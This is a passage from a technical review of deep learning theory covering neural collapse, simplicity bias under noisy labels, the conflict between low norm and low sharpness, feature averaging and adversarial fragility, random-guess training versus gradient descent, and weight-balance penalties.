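Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that training inputs have positive inner products within each class and negative ones between classes, that the weights start small, and that every neuron starts exactly balanced. As training time goes to infinity, the hidden responses to each class converge to a single direction, although their lengths can differ, and the directions for different classes become orthogonal. With more than two classes,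 the proof also needs each neuron to start fairly well aligned with one class.

A test of the prediction used the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Approximating the raw images with three principal components left a relative error of about 61%, compared with about 0.2% for the trained network's hidden responses.

The theorem does not imply between-neuron balance. With two classes, each neuron j that responds to the positive class ends with incoming weights proportional to gⱼu and an outgoing weight proportional to gⱼ, where u is the direction with the largest margin for that class. Each neuron is balanced, but the numbers gⱼ can be very unequal. They affect the output only through the sum of their squares, so this inequality does not change any prediction.

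Min and colleagues assume exact within-neuron balance to make the analysis tractable, but their experiments do not require it. The experiments measure how far the responses collapse, so they do not show whether collapse reduces the error on new images.

### Predicting better by not fitting the data

When labels are noisy, an exact fit also fits the noise, so a network may predict better if training never reaches one. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, prove that training can fail to reach an exact fit however wide the network is. Their labels are a linear function β* · x plus independent noise, and gradient flow trains both layers on the squared loss.

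With enough examples, early alignment leaves only two useful directions. The positive neurons become active on exactly the examples with β* · x > 0, and from then on they behave like one neuron, growing until they reach the least-squares fit on that half of the data. The negative neurons do the same on the other half. No neuron is left that could fit the noise on individual examples, so the network stays at these two fits however long training continues.

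The noise adds test error of order d/n for n examples in d dimensions. With 3,000 examples in five dimensions, least squares on each half would add only about 0.3% of the noise variance to the error. If a network fits every noisy label, its extra error does not vanish as n grows with d fixed, and may even increase without limit.

The theorem requires the number of examples to be at least on the order of d³ log d. The input distribution must be symmetric, with a covariance close to the identity and no inputs almost perpendicular to β*. Boursier and Flammarion dropped several of these conditions in their experiments, using ordinary Gaussian inputs and small Gaussian starting weights. In five dimensions, networks stopped fitting the data exactly at about 3,000 examples, and their test loss came close to that of least squares. In ten dimensions, the threshold was near 25,000, roughly the eightfold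 increase that a cubic dependence predicts. Above the threshold, the networks still did slightly worse than least squares because a few neurons that had not aligned went on to fit individual examples.

This is strong evidence that a preference for simple functions can improve prediction, but the effect comes from the neurons' directions and has little to do with balance. In the proof, every neuron starts with an outgoing weight at least twice as large as its incoming norm. The final function depends only on the sums of aⱼwⱼ over the positive and the negative neurons, so it does not matter how evenly the neurons in each group divide the norm.

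The benefit also depends on the target and the number of examples. As described earlier, the same loss of directions made the student fit worse when the teacher had eight neurons and there were only 40 examples. But Boursier and Flammarion found that a student trained on many noisy examples from a five-neuron teacher approximated the teacher accurately without fitting the examples exactly.

### When low norm and low sharpness conflict

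Matveev and colleagues found that a small norm and low sharpness often do not favour the same solutions, as we would expect them to if both indicated a simple function. In their basic experiments, they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent, started every run from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss, so only the step size varied.

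The final norm and sharpness hardly changed with the step size s while s was below a critical value. Above that value, the sharpness fell in proportion to 1/s and the norm generally rose. The critical value was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches before the same stopping point. The trade-off between sharpness and norm also appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, and with several norms.

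Small step sizes gave the smallest norms but never the best test error. On MNIST with the squared loss, test error was lowest at intermediate step sizes. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with the cross-entropy loss and absent with the squared loss.

Large steps can make neurons more balanced, but balancing cannot be the main reason sharpness fell here. Balancing neurons without changing the function would have lowered the ℓ2 norm, but the norm rose.

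Matveev and colleagues explain the conflict with a diagonal linear network whose output is Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 3. The table compares three exact fits and gives the test error of each for standard Gaussian inputs.

| Exact fit | w₁² and w₂² | Squared norm of w | Sharpness | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
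| Smallest norm | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True function | 1 and 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 3 and 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The smallest-norm fit uses only the largest input coordinate, and the flattest fit uses only the smallest coordinate. The true function lies between them. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot settle at a sharpness above 20, which excludes the smallest-norm fit but still allows the true function. A suitable step size can therefore improve the prediction, but a larger one can make it worse.

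Each coordinate in this network uses the same incoming and outgoing weight, so every neuron is perfectly balanced in all three solutions, yet their test errors range from 0 to 5.

### Accurate but fragile networks

A simple function can classify ordinary test examples well and still fail after small, deliberate changes to the inputs. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study inputs that form k clusters in d dimensions, with orthogonal centres of length √d. The clusters are divided into two groups, and each input's label is given by its cluster's group. Gradient descent trains the incoming weights of a ReLU network from small initial values, while the outgoing weights stay fixed.

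Li, Pan and colleagues prove that all the neurons with positive outgoing weights end close to the same vector, a multiple of the average of the positive cluster centres, rather than each specialising in one cluster. Similarly, the neurons with negative outgoing weights end close to a multiple of the average of the negative centres. The network classifies almost every new example correctly, but a change of order √(d/k) to each input makes it misclassify almost all of them. Other networks can withstand changes of order √d.

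The synthetic experiment used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class. Without noise, subtracting a tenth of every positive cluster's centre from a positive input and adding a tenth of every negative cluster's centre brings an averaging network to the point of changing its answer. This change has length 17.5. The centres are 78 apart, so moving an input halfway to the nearest centre of the other class would take a change of length 39.

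Training with more detailed labels removed the problem. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained a network to identify the cluster and then combined its answers into two classes, each neuron learned a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstood changes to its input of order √d. ResNet-18 networks trained on the ten original classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 also resisted deliberate changes better than networks trained on two merged classes.

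Between-neuron balance does not explain this difference. In the averaging network, neurons of the same sign have nearly equal norms, and so do neurons that share a cluster in the more robust network. The two networks differ in the directions their neurons have learned. The averaging network is also consistent with the claim that simple functions generalise to test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs.

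### Good predictions without gradient descent

Some researchers argue that the structure of a network matters more than the method that trains it. One way to test this is to draw random weights until they fit the data, a method called Guess and Check. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check predicted about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in that comparison and found that Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

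Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settle the question for the simpler problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, using a product of weight matrices with or without an activation function between them. They prove that for linear and tanh activations, among others, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance as the width grows. The product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the unmeasured parts. For two linear layers and suitable measurements, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights recovers the matrix with high probability.

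Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank 1. If the activation is linear, the product is normalised, and the target also has rank 1, then a random fit approaches the target as depth increases. The probability of a large error falls at least as fast as the inverse of the depth.

Alexander and colleagues confirmed both effects using 15 measurements and 5 × 5 matrices of rank 1. Guess and Check did worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations.

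With linear layers, we can replace the weights of any random guess with perfectly balanced ones that have the same product, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Guess and Check would then return only balanced networks, but in the wide case their predictions would still be no better than chance. Gradient descent must therefore contribute something other than balance, namely a bias towards low-rank products.

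Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for random ReLU networks. They choose uniformly among all the networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples to within a tolerance τ and whose weights stay within fixed limits. If a smaller network of width w and depth d approximates the true function closely enough, the probability of an error above τ on a new input is at most of order

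wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Doubling W doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The bound is good when n is large because a small network corresponds to a large volume of settings of the big one, which soon outweighs the volume of fits that predict badly.

This does not contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues, because the bound becomes useless if W grows while n stays fixed. Madhow and Wang also allow m corrupted labels, which add a term of order Wdm/n, so the bound is then informative only if the corrupted fraction m/n is well below 1/(Wd). This learner is infeasible to run on a large network, so it is not an alternative to gradient descent. But the bound shows that, with enough data, networks can generalise without a preference for balanced weights during training.

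### Experiments that change balance directly

Few experiments deliberately change the imbalance and then measure the error on new data, and the ones described earlier give mixed results. Starting with balanced weights helped in Azulay and colleagues' sparse regression experiments, whereas a deliberate imbalance helped Kunin, Raventós and colleagues' transformer generalise sooner. Rebalancing the query and key matrices helped in Kim's experiments only after Kim had made them extremely unbalanced.

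*Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) gives more direct support for balance. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss by computing a second gradient at every step. The paper shows that SAM also favours balanced solutions when the model contains a product of two sets of weights. LoRA, a method for adapting language models, trains two small matrices and adds their product to an existing weight matrix. A penalty that encourages balance improved LoRA's test performance on three tasks with the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT, and avoided 95% of SAM's extra computation.

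This penalty depends on the data and acts throughout training, so it may help in ways other than balancing the final weights. A cleaner test would be to train several rescaled copies of the same network to the same loss and compare their test errors. Any differences would have to come from the path training took.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate which explicit penalty would reproduce the effect of a training method, then retrain the network with that penalty to check the estimate. One could include a penalty on imbalance among the candidate penalties and measure how much of the difference in test error it reproduces.
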